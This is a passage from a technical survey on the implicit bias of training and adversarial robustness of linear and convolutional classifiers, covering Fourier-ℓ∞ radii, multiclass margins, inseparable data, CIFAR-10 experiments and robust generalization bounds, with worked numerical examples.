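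The possible loss of radius grows with depth. With four layers, the cosine classifier has a penalty of 2, so a classifier with a single non-zero coefficient of size less than 2 would have a smaller penalty, and the radius could fall to half the best. In general, if a maximally robust classifier has s non-zero Fourier coefficients, its penalty is at most s^(L/2 − 1) times its Fourier-ℓ1 norm. The classifier with the smallest penalty therefore has at least s^(1 − L/2) times the best radius, which is 1/√s of the best for three layers and 1/s for four.

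### Which solution training finds

The guarantee above applies to the global minimum of the penalty, which training may not reach. For two layers, the optimality condition limits the weighted sum z of training points at every frequency, including those where the classifier's coefficient is zero. For deeper networks, Gunasekar and colleagues' condition restricts z only at frequencies where the coefficient is nonzero. On the four-pixel data, the constant classifier and the cosine classifier both satisfy the condition for deeper networks. A mixture with a coefficient of 0.50 at frequency zero and 0.29 at each of the cosine's two frequencies also satisfies it, although its penalty of 1.85 is higher than either classifier's.

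A deep network can get stuck using one frequency because a small change at another has too little effect on the combined coefficient. Suppose a three-layer network uses only the cosine, and we raise each layer's coefficient at frequency zero from 0 to a small ε. The total squared length grows by 3ε², but the combined coefficient grows by only ε³, which is too little to make up for the added length when ε is small enough. In a two-layer network, both grow like ε², so even a tiny change shows which frequency needs less squared length for the same margin.

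Vardi, Shamir and Srebro (2021), in *On Margin Maximization in Linear and ReLU Networks*, studied how good such stationary points are when the margin problem is written in terms of the layers' weights. In fully connected linear networks of any depth, gradient flow reaches a global optimum. In networks with missing or shared weights, the limit may not even be a local optimum, and they warn that the ℓ_{2/L} characterization may then fail. Most of their counterexamples use specially chosen starting weights, so they don't show how often random starting weights lead to a poor limit. For linear networks of every depth, including convolutional ones, they prove only that each layer is optimal given the others. The constant classifier meets this condition because, if two of the three layers have a zero coefficient at some frequency, no change to the remaining layer can make the network use that frequency.

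For the four-pixel data, we can work out where gradient flow goes. Suppose that at each frequency k all three layers start with the same positive coefficient ρ[k]. During training,

1/ρ[k] at time τ = 1/ρ[k] at the start − τ · |x̂[k]|,

where τ is a rescaled time. The frequency with the largest product of starting coefficient and input strength reaches infinity first, and the others stop at finite values. If all frequencies start equal, the cosine wins and the network becomes maximally robust, even though it misses the minimum of its own penalty. With starting coefficients of 0.1, it has 99.9% of the best Fourier-ℓ∞ radius by the time the loss is 10⁻⁶. If frequency zero starts more than 1.2 times as large as the pair, the constant wins and the radius tends to 0.83. With four layers a factor of 1.10 is enough.

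Random filters easily differ by that much from one frequency to another, so the architecture and the data alone do not determine a deeper network's robustness profile. In a two-layer network, by contrast, the strongest frequency always eventually dominates.

### The radius with several classes

A linear classifier for K classes has one weight vector w_c per class and predicts the class with the highest score w_c·x. To turn a prediction of class c into class j, an attacker has to close the gap between two scores, and a perturbation δ changes that gap by (w_c − w_j)·δ. The attacker then picks the easiest rival. Hein and Andriushchenko (2017), in *Formal Guarantees on the Robustness of a Classifier against Adversarial Manipulation*, give the resulting radius, which is exact for linear classifiers:

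r = the smallest value, over all j ≠ c, of (w_c − w_j)·x / ‖w_c − w_j‖′.

They state it for the ordinary spatial norms, but the argument works in any norm, including Fourier-ℓ∞. *Sparse Representations Improve Adversarial Robustness of Neural Network Classifiers* (2025) applies the same reasoning to a linear layer followed by class weights. The layers have to be multiplied together before taking the difference and its norm.

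We can infer little about r from the sizes of the individual weight vectors, because adding the same vector to every w_c can make them all arbitrarily large without changing any prediction or radius. The bound ‖w_c − w_j‖′ ≤ ‖w_c‖′ + ‖w_j‖′ is valid but can therefore be very loose.

With two classes, rescaling the single difference gives the minimum-norm problem. With three or more, each pair has its own denominator, and no single rescaling normalizes them all. The best radius can still be computed, because for a trial value r, requiring every gap (w_c − w_j)·x to be at least r · ‖w_c − w_j‖′ is a convex constraint on the weights. Standard software can test whether it can be met and search for the largest r that works.

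### What training controls instead

Results on training use a single norm for all the class weights, which form the rows of one matrix W. The multiclass margin γ of a classifier is the smallest gap between the score of the correct class and that of any rival class, over all training points, divided by a norm of W. Fan, Schmidt and Thrampoulidis (2025), in *Implicit bias of Normalized Steepest Descent in Multiclass Classification*, prove that on separable data, normalized steepest descent on the cross-entropy loss, the standard loss for several classes, drives γ to its largest possible value when γ is defined with the same norm that measures the steps. Their theorem covers norms of the entries of W and norms of its singular values.

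For the ℓp norm, the norm of the difference between two rows is at most the sum of their norms, which is at most 2^(1 − 1/p) times the norm of the whole matrix. Dividing the smallest gap by this quantity gives a lower bound on the radius. For the spectral norm, the factor is √2, because the difference between two rows is W multiplied by a vector with one entry of 1, one of −1, and zeros elsewhere.

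| Method | Norm of W | Perturbations | Radius at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinate descent | sum of absolute entries | ℓ∞ | γ |
| Normalized gradient descent | Euclidean length of all entries | ℓ2 | γ/√2 |
| Sign gradient descent, Adam | largest absolute entry | ℓ1 | γ/2 |
| Spectral descent | largest singular value | ℓ2 | γ/√2 |

With two classes, the classifier with the largest γ can divide the difference between the two rows equally between them, so the bound becomes an equality.

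As in the binary case, the rest of the table depends on the details of training. For Adam, Fan and colleagues prove convergence when they leave out the small stability constant in the optimizer's denominators. In their experiments with the constant included, the weights first moved toward the largest max-norm margin, then toward the largest ℓ2 margin once the gradients had become small compared with the constant. Adam would then shift from favouring robustness to ℓ1 perturbations to favouring robustness to ℓ2 ones, though they consider the training times needed for that unrealistic at the usual settings. For mini-batches with momentum, Li and colleagues' bound ρ is also a multiclass margin, so the same factors convert it into a guaranteed radius.

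### A three-class disagreement

The largest margin and the largest radius can require different classifiers. Suppose there are three training points with two pixels each: (8, 2) in class A, (8, −2) in class B, and (−3, 0) in class C. For ℓ∞ perturbations, the relevant training norm is the sum of absolute weights. No classifier can have a radius above 2, which is half the ℓ∞ distance between the points of A and B.

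| Weights of A, B and C | Smallest gap | Sum of absolute weights | Margin γ | ℓ∞ radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 3), (0, −3), (−4, 0) | 12 | 10 | 1.2 | 1.71 (86%) |
| (0, 6), (0, 0), (−4, 0) | 12 | 10 | 1.2 | 1.20 (60%) |
| (0, 3), (0, −3), (−6, 0) | 12 | 12 | 1.0 | 2.00 (100%) |

The largest possible margin is 1.2, because separating A from B by a gap of 12 takes weights of total size 6 on the second pixel, and separating C from both takes at least 4 on the first. Every classifier with that margin either has the weights in the first row or splits the 6 differently between A and B. None of these classifiers has a radius above 1.71, and the most robust classifier has a lower margin.

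At the point of class C, an attacker can raise A's score through the weights on the second pixel, which only serve to tell A from B. A larger weight for C on the first pixel would compensate. But it would also reduce the margin, because it increases the norm of the weights without increasing the smallest gap, which is between A and B.

The first two classifiers have the same margin but very different radii. Fan and colleagues' theorem concerns the margin, so it doesn't determine whether coordinate descent approaches the first or the second. The second classifier's radius is exactly γ, so the bound in the table of methods cannot be improved for this norm.

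### Several outputs and several layers

Gunasekar and colleagues did not settle the case of networks with several outputs. They note that earlier results on matrix problems imply that fully connected networks with two layers are biased toward a small nuclear norm, the sum of the singular values of W, whereas training W directly favours a small Euclidean length. Depth therefore matters with several outputs even where it has no effect with one. They suspect that adding more layers would favour matrices with fewer and fewer non-zero singular values.

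For a two-layer convolutional network, the cheapest-cost argument suggests what to expect. Let one filter feed a separate final vector for each class. The smallest total squared length that produces given class weights is then

2 · Σ √(Σ |ŵ_c[k]|²), with the outer sum over frequencies k and the inner sum over classes c.

Minimizing this quantity favours using few frequencies and sharing them across classes, because a class adds less to the sum when it uses a frequency that other classes already use. The Fourier-ℓ1 norm of the difference between any two classes' weight vectors is at most √2 times the sum over frequencies, so a guarantee on the Fourier-ℓ∞ radius still holds up to a factor of √2. As with one output, this does not prove that gradient descent minimizes the norm.

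The three-class example carries over if its two numbers become the Fourier coefficients of a four-pixel signal at frequencies 0 and 2. The points are then (5, 3, 5, 3), (3, 5, 3, 5) and a constant −1.5. Among networks with a smallest gap of 12, only one now minimizes the favoured norm. Its coefficients at the two frequencies are (4/3, 3) for A, (4/3, −3) for B and (−8/3, 0) for C. Its Fourier-ℓ∞ radius is 12/7 ≈ 1.71, while the best linear classifier reaches 2. With three classes, a two-layer network that fully minimized its favoured norm could therefore still fall short of maximal robustness in the norm for which the two-class theorem guarantees it.

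## Data that no linear classifier separates

The argument so far requires a linear classifier that labels the whole training set correctly. For natural images, such a classifier rarely exists, because large collections contain many more images than each image has pixels, and their classes overlap. The radius formula still holds at every point that a classifier labels correctly. But there is no positive margin to maximize, because every choice of weights gives at least one training point a signed score of zero or less. The minimum-norm problem, which requires signed scores of at least 1, therefore has no solution.

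Faghri and colleagues remark that the maximum-margin problem does not need separable data, because a classifier with a negative margin can still satisfy its constraints. But their formulation allows any dual norm of w up to 1, so setting w = 0 gives a margin of zero, which is better than any negative margin. The optimum can be negative only if we fix the norm at 1. The solution then minimizes the distance by which the worst training point lies on the wrong side, so a single mislabelled outlier can determine it. Ordinary training does not optimize for this classifier, and its result depends on how the classes overlap. As before, b = 0, and the worked examples are original calculations.

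### Splitting the training set

Ji and Telgarsky (2018), in *Risk and parameter convergence of logistic regression*, proved that every training set splits in exactly one way into a separable part and an overlapping part. A point belongs to the separable part if some weight vector gives it a positive signed score and gives no training point a negative one. The remaining points form the overlapping part, where any weight vector that gives one point a positive signed score gives another a negative one.

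The two parts affect the logistic loss, log(1 + exp(−s)) for a signed score s, in different ways. On the separable part the loss can approach zero, but only if the scores grow without limit. On the overlapping part it has a minimum at finite scores, and exactly one weight vector in the span of the overlapping inputs (the set of their weighted sums) reaches it. This description concerns the loss as a function of w, so it applies to any network that computes a linear function. It leaves three cases for inseparable data:

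1. All points overlap, and their inputs span the whole space.
2. All points overlap, but their inputs leave some directions unused.
3. Some points are separable and others overlap.

### Overlapping inputs that span the space

In the first case, the loss has a single, finite minimizer. A plain linear model and a convolutional network that both reach the global minimum therefore have the same w and the same robust radii.

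A two-layer convolutional network reaches the minimizer of the loss under gradient flow from almost any initialization. If the two layers start with different magnitudes at every frequency, the learning rates derived earlier stay above some positive value. The loss then keeps falling until its gradient with respect to w vanishes, which happens only at the minimizer. The same argument works for deeper networks if all layers start with different magnitudes at each frequency, although the lower bound on the rates may be much smaller.

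Repeated inputs make the minimizer easy to compute. Suppose an input x appears three times with label +1 and once with label −1. With s = w·x, the total loss on these copies is 3·log(1 + exp(−s)) + log(1 + exp(s)). Its slope is (exp(s) − 3)/(1 + exp(s)), which is zero when s = ln 3 ≈ 1.10. In general, the loss on an input with p positive and q negative labels is smallest when s = ln(p/q).

The training point x = (4, 2, 1, −1) from the earlier examples now has three positive labels and one negative. Three more inputs each have a single bright pixel, in the second, third and fourth positions respectively, and each has one positive and one negative label. Minimizing the logistic loss gives these three inputs a score of zero, so the last three weights are zero and the first is (ln 3)/4 ≈ 0.27.

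These weights are proportional to (1, 0, 0, 0). In the earlier comparison, that classifier had the largest ℓ∞ radius at x but only 67% of the best Fourier-ℓ∞ radius. A two-layer convolutional network trained to convergence therefore ends with equal weight on every frequency. On the separable set containing only (4, 2, 1, −1) and its negative, the same network tended toward frequency zero alone. Here the data determine every weight, and the architecture affects only the path and speed of training.

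### One input with conflicting labels

If the three single-pixel inputs are removed, only x remains, with its three positive labels and one negative. Every w with w·x = ln 3 then minimizes the loss, whatever its components in the other three dimensions. The same happens whenever overlapping inputs leave some directions unused. Training determines the score of each input, and the implicit bias determines the rest of w, as in a regression problem with more weights than equations.

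For a plain linear model, every gradient is a multiple of x, so training can only add multiples of x to the starting weights. If the weights start at zero, they end at (ln 3/22)·x, which gives the largest possible ℓ2 radius at x. If they start at (0, 0, 1, 1), which gives x a score of zero, they end at (0, 0, 1, 1) + (ln 3/22)·x, and the ℓ∞ radius at x is 0.48, compared with 2.75 from the zero start. On separable data the weights would keep growing and eventually make this difference negligible, but here they stop growing, so the difference remains.

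For the two-layer convolutional network, let the filter again start at (2α, 0, 0, 0) and the final layer at zero. The weights follow the path from the earlier calculation,

|ŵ[k]| = (α²/2) · sinh(2τ|x̂[k]|),

but now τ stops increasing when w·x reaches ln 3. The table shows the radii at x at the end of training, as shares of the largest distance possible for a boundary through the origin.

| Starting size α | Fourier-ℓ∞ | ℓ2 | ℓ∞ | ℓ1 |
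|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 79% | 100% | 69% | 69% |
| 1 | 79% | 100% | 69% | 69% |
| 0.1 | 87% | 89% | 57% | 72% |
| 0.01 | 96% | 71% | 42% | 74% |
| Limit as α → 0 | 100% | 64% | 38% | 75% |

With α = 1 or more, the network is nearly the same as a plain linear model trained from zero. With a small α, it resists Fourier-ℓ∞ perturbations and has a smaller ℓ∞ radius, as the Fourier prediction says it should. Training longer does not change any row, because these networks have already reached a global minimum.

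The share of positive labels also affects where training ends. With conflicting labels, the weights follow the same path as on the separable training set, but they stop at the score ln r when there are r positive labels for each negative one. On the separable set, the exponential loss at score s is exp(−s), so training reaches the same point when its loss is 1/r. The earlier table of Fourier-ℓ∞ shares therefore applies here too. With 100 positive labels for each negative one, the network with α = 0.1 ends at 90% of the largest Fourier-ℓ∞ radius, and with a million it ends at 93%.

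We can also write down what the network minimizes. Solving the formula for τ shows that arcsinh(2|ŵ[k]|/α²) is proportional to |x̂[k]|, and this is the optimality condition for the problem

minimize Σ φ(|ŵ[k]|) subject to w·x = ln 3, where φ(a) is the integral of arcsinh(2r/α²) from r = 0 to a.

For coefficients much smaller than α², φ is close to a²/α², so training favors a small Euclidean norm. For much larger coefficients, φ grows linearly apart from a slowly changing logarithm, so training favors something closer to a small Fourier-ℓ1 norm. Yun and colleagues found the same kind of interpolation for regression with the squared loss.

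*Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Reparametrized Models* (2022) gives a general version. For "commuting" parametrizations, gradient flow on a model's parameters is equivalent to mirror flow on w, which is gradient flow in coordinates defined by a convex function that depends only on the parametrization and the starting weights. A two-layer convolutional network does not satisfy the commuting condition in general, because its Fourier coefficients are complex and their phases can change during training. With a single input and the initialization used here, the phases stay fixed, so the explicit formula for φ is available.

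With an explicit penalty, the solution no longer depends on the starting point. If we minimize the loss plus λ times the Fourier-ℓ1 norm and let λ shrink to zero, the solution approaches the minimizer of the loss that has the smallest Fourier-ℓ1 norm. For the single input x, this is (ln 3/6)·(1, 1, 1, 1), the classifier in the last row of the table. In the first case the penalty doesn't change the limit, because the loss has only one minimizer.

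### Data that are partly separable

In the third case, the weights w grow without bound, but only in some directions. Ji and Telgarsky analysed a linear model trained by gradient descent on the logistic or exponential loss, starting from zero weights. The component of w in the span of the overlapping inputs converges to the finite minimizer for those points. The rest of w grows like the logarithm of training time. Its direction converges to the one with the largest ℓ2 margin on the separable points, among directions that give every overlapping input a score of zero.

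The direction of w converges to the same maximum-margin direction, since the finite component becomes negligible relative to the rest of w. Convergence is slow, and Ji and Telgarsky's bound on the squared distance between the two directions shrinks only like log log t / log t.

As training continues, the score of a separable point grows together with the norm of w, and its radius tends to a positive limit. The score of an overlapping point converges to a finite value while the norm keeps growing, so its radius shrinks to zero. Longer training therefore makes overlapping points less robust, even though their labels and scores hardly change.

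A two-pixel example shows this. Suppose the data contain the point (1, 0) four times, three with a positive label and one with a negative label, and the point (1, 1) once, with a positive label. Under gradient flow from zero on the average loss of these five points, the first weight tends to ln 3 and the second grows without limit. The ℓ2 radii at the correctly classified points are approximately as follows.

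| Training time t | Radius at (1, 0) | Radius at (1, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 10³ | 0.25 | 1.22 |
| 10⁶ | 0.10 | 1.09 |
| 10¹² | 0.04 | 1.04 |
| Limit | 0 | 1 |

Without the point (1, 1), the final radius at (1, 0) would be 1. Adding this one separable point therefore removes all the robustness of the four overlapping points in the limit.

The vanishing radius does not depend on the architecture. As any linear network drives the logistic loss to its infimum, its weights and its scores on the separable points must grow without bound, while its scores on the overlapping points stay finite. The radii of the overlapping points therefore tend to zero in every norm, including Fourier-ℓ∞. The direction in which the weights grow, however, probably depends on the architecture. For a two-layer convolutional network, the natural guess is the direction with the smallest Fourier-ℓ1 norm among those with zero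 scores on the overlapping points and scores of at least 1 on the separable points. Gunasekar and colleagues' theorem covers only separable data. They describe Ji and Telgarsky's extension as an important relaxation and ask for a finer comparison between the training path and the solutions of explicitly regularized problems.

### Allowing some errors

Another response to inseparable data is to change the goal and accept some errors in return for robustness. Faghri and colleagues define such a version in an appendix. They fix an allowance ξ for the average worst-case loss and ask for the largest perturbation size ε that some classifier can withstand within it. For a linear classifier and the hinge loss, which is 1 − s for signed scores s below 1 and zero otherwise, the condition is

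average of max(0, 1 − yᵢ(w·xᵢ) + ε‖w‖′) ≤ ξ.

The allowance ξ is an arbitrary constant that controls a trade-off between accuracy and robustness, which the original definition of a maximally robust classifier avoided. If ξ is 1 or more, zero weights satisfy the condition for every ε, so the problem has no finite answer. If ξ is below the smallest average hinge loss that any classifier can reach without an attack, no weights satisfy the condition. Faghri and colleagues did not study this version further, partly because of the extra constant and partly because a norm inside the hinge loss makes the problem harder to solve.

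A training set of ten two-pixel points, all labeled +1, illustrates the trade-off. Seven points are at (1, 0.2), one is at (1, −0.2) and two are at (−1, 0.2). No linear classifier through the origin labels all ten correctly, because (1, −0.2) and (−1, 0.2) are negatives of each other. The attacker may change each pixel by up to ε.

| Weights | Correct without attack | ℓ∞ radius at the correct points |
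|---|---|---|
| (0, 1) | 9 of 10 | 0.2 |
| (1, 0) | 8 of 10 | 1.0 |

For ε below 0.2, the first classifier has the highest possible robust accuracy, 90%. For ε between 0.2 and 1, no linear classifier through the origin exceeds the second classifier's 80%. The most robust classifier depends on ε, so we have to choose a perturbation size before training, as in adversarial training.

The more common approach in practice is to put the norm outside the hinge loss, as a penalty c‖w‖′ added to the total loss. Xu, Caramanis and Mannor (2008), in *Robustness and Regularization of Support Vector Machines*, proved that on inseparable data this is exactly a robust training problem with a different attacker. The attacker has one total budget c and can divide it among all the training points, so that the sizes of the perturbations add up to at most c. The argument has two steps:

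1. The data are inseparable, so for any classifier some training point is on the wrong side of the boundary. Its hinge loss is already on the sloping part. If the attacker spends the whole budget on this point, the total loss rises by exactly c‖w‖′.
2. The hinge loss never rises faster than the signed score falls. Dividing the budget among several points therefore cannot raise the total loss by more than c‖w‖′.

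The norm outside the loss thus protects against an attacker who can perturb a few points a lot or many points slightly, while the norm inside the loss protects against one who can perturb every point by the full ε. Xu and colleagues observe that the smallest set of separate budgets that contains their shared budget allows perturbations with a total size of n·c for n training points. They consider this set overly conservative for noise that does not hit every point in the worst way at once. Separate budgets are the more natural model for adversarial examples, because an attacker can perturb each new image separately.

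With a Fourier-ℓ1 penalty on overlapping data, this equivalence gives a guarantee against Fourier-ℓ∞ perturbations with a shared budget, but not a radius for any particular image. The equivalence is exact only for the hinge loss. The slope of the logistic loss is always less than 1, so with that loss the penalty overestimates the damage an attacker can do.

### Linear networks on CIFAR-10

Ortega Caro, Ju and colleagues (2020), in *Local Convolutions Cause an Implicit Bias towards High Frequency Adversarial Examples*, trained linear networks on CIFAR-10, a set of real images whose classes overlap. They compared fully connected networks, convolutional networks with filters as wide as the image, and convolutional networks with narrow filters, each with one or three hidden layers. They then multiplied each network's layers together and computed the Fourier coefficients of the resulting weights.

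| Linear network | Fourier-ℓ1 norm | ℓ2 norm | Ratio | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, 1 hidden layer | 2,232 | 547 | 4.1 | 41% |
| Full-width convolution, 1 hidden layer | 1,598 | 545 | 2.9 | 41% |
| Narrow filters, 1 hidden layer | 2,623 | 501 | 5.2 | 41% |
| Fully connected, 3 hidden layers | 2,168 | 554 | 3.9 | 41% |
| Full-width convolution, 3 hidden layers | 1,418 | 523 | 2.7 | 36% |
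| Narrow filters, 3 hidden layers | 2,392 | 499 | 4.8 | 41% |

With one hidden layer, the full-width network has a Fourier-ℓ1 norm 28% below that of the fully connected network, at almost the same Euclidean length and accuracy, as a bias toward few frequencies would produce. Adding layers lowers the full-width network's norm by a further 11%, but also lowers its accuracy. Among the convolutional networks, only those with full-width filters have smaller Fourier-ℓ1 norms than the fully connected networks. Those with narrow filters have the largest norms of all, although Ortega Caro and colleagues summarize the results by saying that convolutional models have smaller norms.

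Computing robust radii from these norms would also require the networks' scores. If the full-width network's scores were also 28% lower than the fully connected network's, its Fourier-ℓ∞ radii would be no larger. Because CIFAR-10 has ten classes, the radius depends on the norm of the difference between two classes' weights.

The ratio column gives some information about robustness because, for a single weight vector, the Fourier-ℓ1 norm divided by the ℓ2 norm equals the ℓ2 radius divided by the Fourier-ℓ∞ radius at every input. If the same ratios hold for the differences between the classes' weight vectors, the ℓ2 radius is about 2.9 times the Fourier-ℓ∞ radius for the full-width network and 4.1 times for the fully connected one. The full-width network's Fourier-ℓ∞ radius is then a larger fraction of its ℓ2 radius, but the ratios don't determine which network has the larger radius in either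 norm.

When training stopped also matters. Ortega Caro and colleagues trained each model for at least 40 epochs (passes through the data) and kept the epoch with the highest accuracy. With 50,000 training images and 3,072 numbers per image, the data very probably belong to the first case, in which all the inputs overlap and span the space. Because every one of these architectures can represent any linear classifier, training them to the global minimum would give them all the same weights, except for a vector that can be added to every class's weights without changing a prediction. The differences in the table would then mostly reflect where each network was on its training path when training stopped.

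A second experiment supports this reading. The researchers added a faint pattern to every training and test image. Each class had its own pattern, which was non-zero at only a random 20% or 10% of the Fourier coefficients. The table shows test accuracy for the linear networks.

| Linear network | Original images | Pattern on 20% of coefficients | Pattern on 10% of coefficients |
|---|---|---|---|
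| Fully connected | 40.8% | 53.3% | 45.3% |
| Full-width convolution | 41.8% | 70.3% | 79.6% |
| Narrow filters | 41.8% | 97.3% | 92.3% |

The full-width network gained more from the sparser pattern, while the fully connected network gained less. This fits a bias toward few frequencies, and it is better evidence for that bias than the norms are because it doesn't depend on the scale of the weights. Such large gaps could not occur if all three networks had reached the same minimizer. Either training stopped well before reaching that minimizer, or the patterns made the classes separable enough for the implicit bias to determine the outcome. But the experiment measured accuracy, not resistance to perturbations.

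Sparsity alone cannot explain why the networks with narrow filters gained the most. Ortega Caro and colleagues attribute the larger gain to a bias toward high frequencies, since a filter confined to a few pixels cannot also be confined to a few frequencies. When they put the class pattern only in the high frequencies, the linear network with narrow filters and three hidden layers reached 98.5%, while its full-width counterpart reached 41.0%.

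The proof of this bias has a gap. One step takes the share of a combined filter's length that lies at low frequencies to be at most the product of the individual filters' shares. Two identical filters with coefficients 2 at the low frequency and 1 at the high one each have a share of 2/√5 = 0.89, so the product is 0.80. But the combined filter has coefficients 4 and 1 and a share of 0.97, which is above that limit. The proof also leaves out the final linear layer, which can reweight the frequencies freely. The support for the high-frequency bias therefore comes from the experiments.

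Ortega Caro and colleagues' attacks don't settle the question of robustness either. With an ℓ∞ limit of 8/255, the attacks changed every linear network's predictions on 100% of the test images, so the success rates cannot show whether full-width networks are more fragile in ℓ∞ than fully connected ones. The researchers also ran ℓ2 and ℓ1 attacks, but none that limited the largest Fourier coefficient.

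They also compared the spectrum of each perturbation with that of the weights and found rank correlations between 0.24 and 0.35 for the linear networks. They had expected perturbations proportional to the weights, and explained the low correlations by noting that a minimal perturbation need not use every direction. For an ℓ∞ limit, a simpler reason is that the worst perturbation follows only the signs of the weights, and a sign pattern can have a very different spectrum from the weights.

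## From the training margin to robust accuracy on new inputs

People usually judge a classifier by its robust accuracy on new inputs, the share that it still labels correctly under the worst perturbation of some size ε. The margin depends only on the training points nearest the boundary, so it doesn't determine how many points withstand perturbations larger than the margin. New inputs can also be closer to the boundary than any training point. This section assumes that the training data are again separable and that b = 0. The worked examples are original calculations.

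### Perturbations larger than the margin

A maximally robust linear classifier has 100% robust accuracy on the training set up to the best radius. At larger radii, no linear classifier reaches 100%, and the margin no longer ranks classifiers by robust accuracy.

Suppose ten training points have label +1, nine at (1, 3) and one at (1, −0.5). The attacker may change each coordinate by up to ε.

| Weights | ℓ∞ radius at the nine points | ℓ∞ radius at the tenth | Robust accuracy, ε = 0.5 | ε = 1.5 | ε = 2.5 |
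|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 1 | 1 | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| (1, 1) | 2 | 0.25 | 90% | 90% | 0% |
| (0, 1) | 3 | misclassified | 90% | 90% | 90% |

At ε = 1.5, the classifier with a quarter of the margin has a robust accuracy of 90%, and the maximally robust one has 0%. A different optimizer would not help, because the weights (1, 0) are the only maximally robust ones, up to scale, in ℓ∞, ℓ2, ℓ1 and Fourier-ℓ∞. Gradient descent, coordinate descent, sign gradient descent and a two-layer convolutional network therefore all tend toward them. Adversarial training at ε = 1.5 instead leads to weights proportional to (0, 1), which minimize the worst-case logistic loss. These weights mislabel the tenth point but give a radius of 3 at the others.

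*How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective* (Risse et al.) proves that for any two disjoint sets of perturbation sizes, there are a data distribution and two classifiers such that one classifier has the lower robust error throughout the first set and the other throughout the second. The paper also reports such reversals among small non-linear networks on CIFAR-10. Of four robust training methods, adversarial training had the lowest robust error at an ℓ∞ limit of 1/255 (38%) but the highest at 8/255 (92%, compared with 73% for the best method).

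For linear classifiers, a reversal in one norm can disappear in another, because changing the norm multiplies each classifier's radii by a factor that depends on its weights. If the tenth point moves to (1, 0.5), the weights (1, 1) have ℓ∞ radii of 2 and 0.75, so they are worse than (1, 0) at ε = 0.9 and better at ε = 1.5. Under ℓ1 perturbations, (1, 1) has radii of 4 and 1.5 and (1, 0) has a radius of 1 on every point, so (1, 1) is never worse.

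### Why new inputs need a separate argument

Suppose the entries of each input are independent standard normal numbers, and some true weights determine the labels. The score w·x then has standard deviation ‖w‖₂. An attacker with limit ε can therefore reach the boundary from a new input with probability P(|Z| ≤ ε‖w‖′/‖w‖₂), where Z is a standard normal number.

Even the true weights, which make no errors without an attack, can lose accuracy under attack. With d = 512 and an ℓ∞ limit of 0.05, true weights that are all +1 or −1 have a robust accuracy of 26%, compared with 92% if only four weights are non-zero and they have equal size. In both cases, a small training set can have a large best radius, but no positive radius holds for every new input.

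### Bounds on robust error

*Rademacher Complexity for Adversarially Robust Generalization* (Yin, Ramchandran and Bartlett, 2018) bounds the gap between training and test robustness under ℓ∞ attacks. *Adversarial Learning Guarantees for Linear Hypotheses and Neural Networks* (Awasthi, Frank and Mohri, 2020) extends the result for linear classifiers to every ℓp attack. Both rely on Rademacher complexity, which measures how well a set of classifiers can fit random signs assigned to the training points. It is the highest correlation between those signs and any classifier's scores, averaged over all sign assignments.

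Let C be the complexity of the signed scores under attack, and fix a threshold ρ in advance. With probability at least 1 − δ over n random training points, every classifier in the set satisfies

robust error on new inputs ≤ (share of training points with signed score below ρ under attack) + 2C/ρ + 3√(ln(2/δ)/(2n)).

The bound uses the whole distribution of training radii, since a classifier may still have a useful guarantee when a few training points have radii below the threshold.

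The attack raises C because it lowers every signed score by the same amount, ε‖w‖′. The sum of n random signs is typically about √n in size, and a classifier can match part of that sum by choosing how large ‖w‖′ is. If V is the largest dual norm in the set, the attack adds at most εV/(2√n) to the attack-free complexity, and the total is at least εV/(2√(2n)).

The largest possible V depends on the norm that limits the weights. If that norm is at most W, the largest V is W times the factor in the table. The Fourier entries are original and follow from the same argument.

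| Perturbation norm | ℓ1 norm of w at most W | ℓ2 norm at most W | ℓ∞ norm at most W | Fourier-ℓ1 norm at most W |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ | 1 | √d | d | √d |
| ℓ2 | 1 | 1 | √d | 1 |
| ℓ1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1/√d |
| Fourier-ℓ∞ | √d | √d | at most d | 1 |

For an ℓ∞ attack on inputs of 3,072 numbers, limiting the ℓ2 norm of the weights instead of their ℓ1 norm multiplies the attack term by 55. This extra factor disappears when the set of classifiers is limited in the norm dual to the attack's norm. Awasthi and colleagues therefore recommend penalizing an ℓp norm with p between 1 and the dual exponent, and their lower bound shows that any larger p reintroduces a dependence on the input dimension. The lower bound concerns the complexity of the whole set of classifiers, so it doesn't prove that a particular trained classifier will do badly.

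With the matched norm, the attack term has a direct reading. Scale a maximally robust classifier to dual norm 1, and let R be the best radius. Every training point then has a signed score of at least R − ε under attack, so ρ can be R − ε, and the attack term becomes ε/((R − ε)√n). Only the part of the margin beyond ε helps. (Letting ρ depend on the data in this way costs a small extra term.)

For K classes, Yin and colleagues proved an upper bound in which the attack term grows like K√K and keeps the same dimension factor. They did not prove a matching lower bound for this case.

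### When the matched norm is not the best

The table compares sets with the same W, but a classifier that fits the data may need a much larger W in one norm than in another. Tsilivis and colleagues, in *The Price of Implicit Bias in Adversarially Robust Generalization*, took this into account. They assumed that some true weights w* label every possible input correctly even under attack, and considered maximum-margin classifiers whose norm is no larger than that of w*. For ℓ∞ attacks, and up to a constant, their bounds on the robust error are

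- with a small ℓ1 norm: ‖w*‖₁ · (max‖x‖∞ · √(2 ln 2d) + ε) / √n,
- with a small ℓ2 norm: ‖w*‖₂ · (max‖x‖₂ + ε√d) / √n,

plus the same term in δ as before. To compare them, let d = 512, and let w* and the inputs have either 512 or 4 non-zero entries, each of size 1. The numerators are then as follows.

| Non-zero entries in w* | Non-zero entries in x | Small ℓ1 norm | Small ℓ2 norm |
|---|---|---|---|
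| 4 | 512 | 14.9 + 4ε | 45.3 + 45.3ε |
| 4 | 4 | 14.9 + 4ε | 4 + 45.3ε |
| 512 | 512 | 1,906 + 512ε | 512 + 512ε |
| 512 | 4 | 1,906 + 512ε | 45.3 + 512ε |

When w* is sparse, the ℓ1 norm, which matches the attack, gives the smaller bound on dense inputs at every ε, and on sparse inputs once ε is large enough. When w* is dense, the attack term is the same for both norms, because the larger ℓ1 norm of w* cancels the dimension factor. The ℓ2 norm then gives the smaller bound, and the difference is large if the inputs are sparse. The ℓ1 norm is therefore a good choice for ℓ∞ robustness mainly when a few pixels determine the label.

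These bounds help to rank the norms but are too loose to predict error rates. With the smaller of the paper's two constants, 1/2, the ℓ2 bound in the third row falls below 100% only with more than 65,000 training points.

### Coordinate descent against gradient descent

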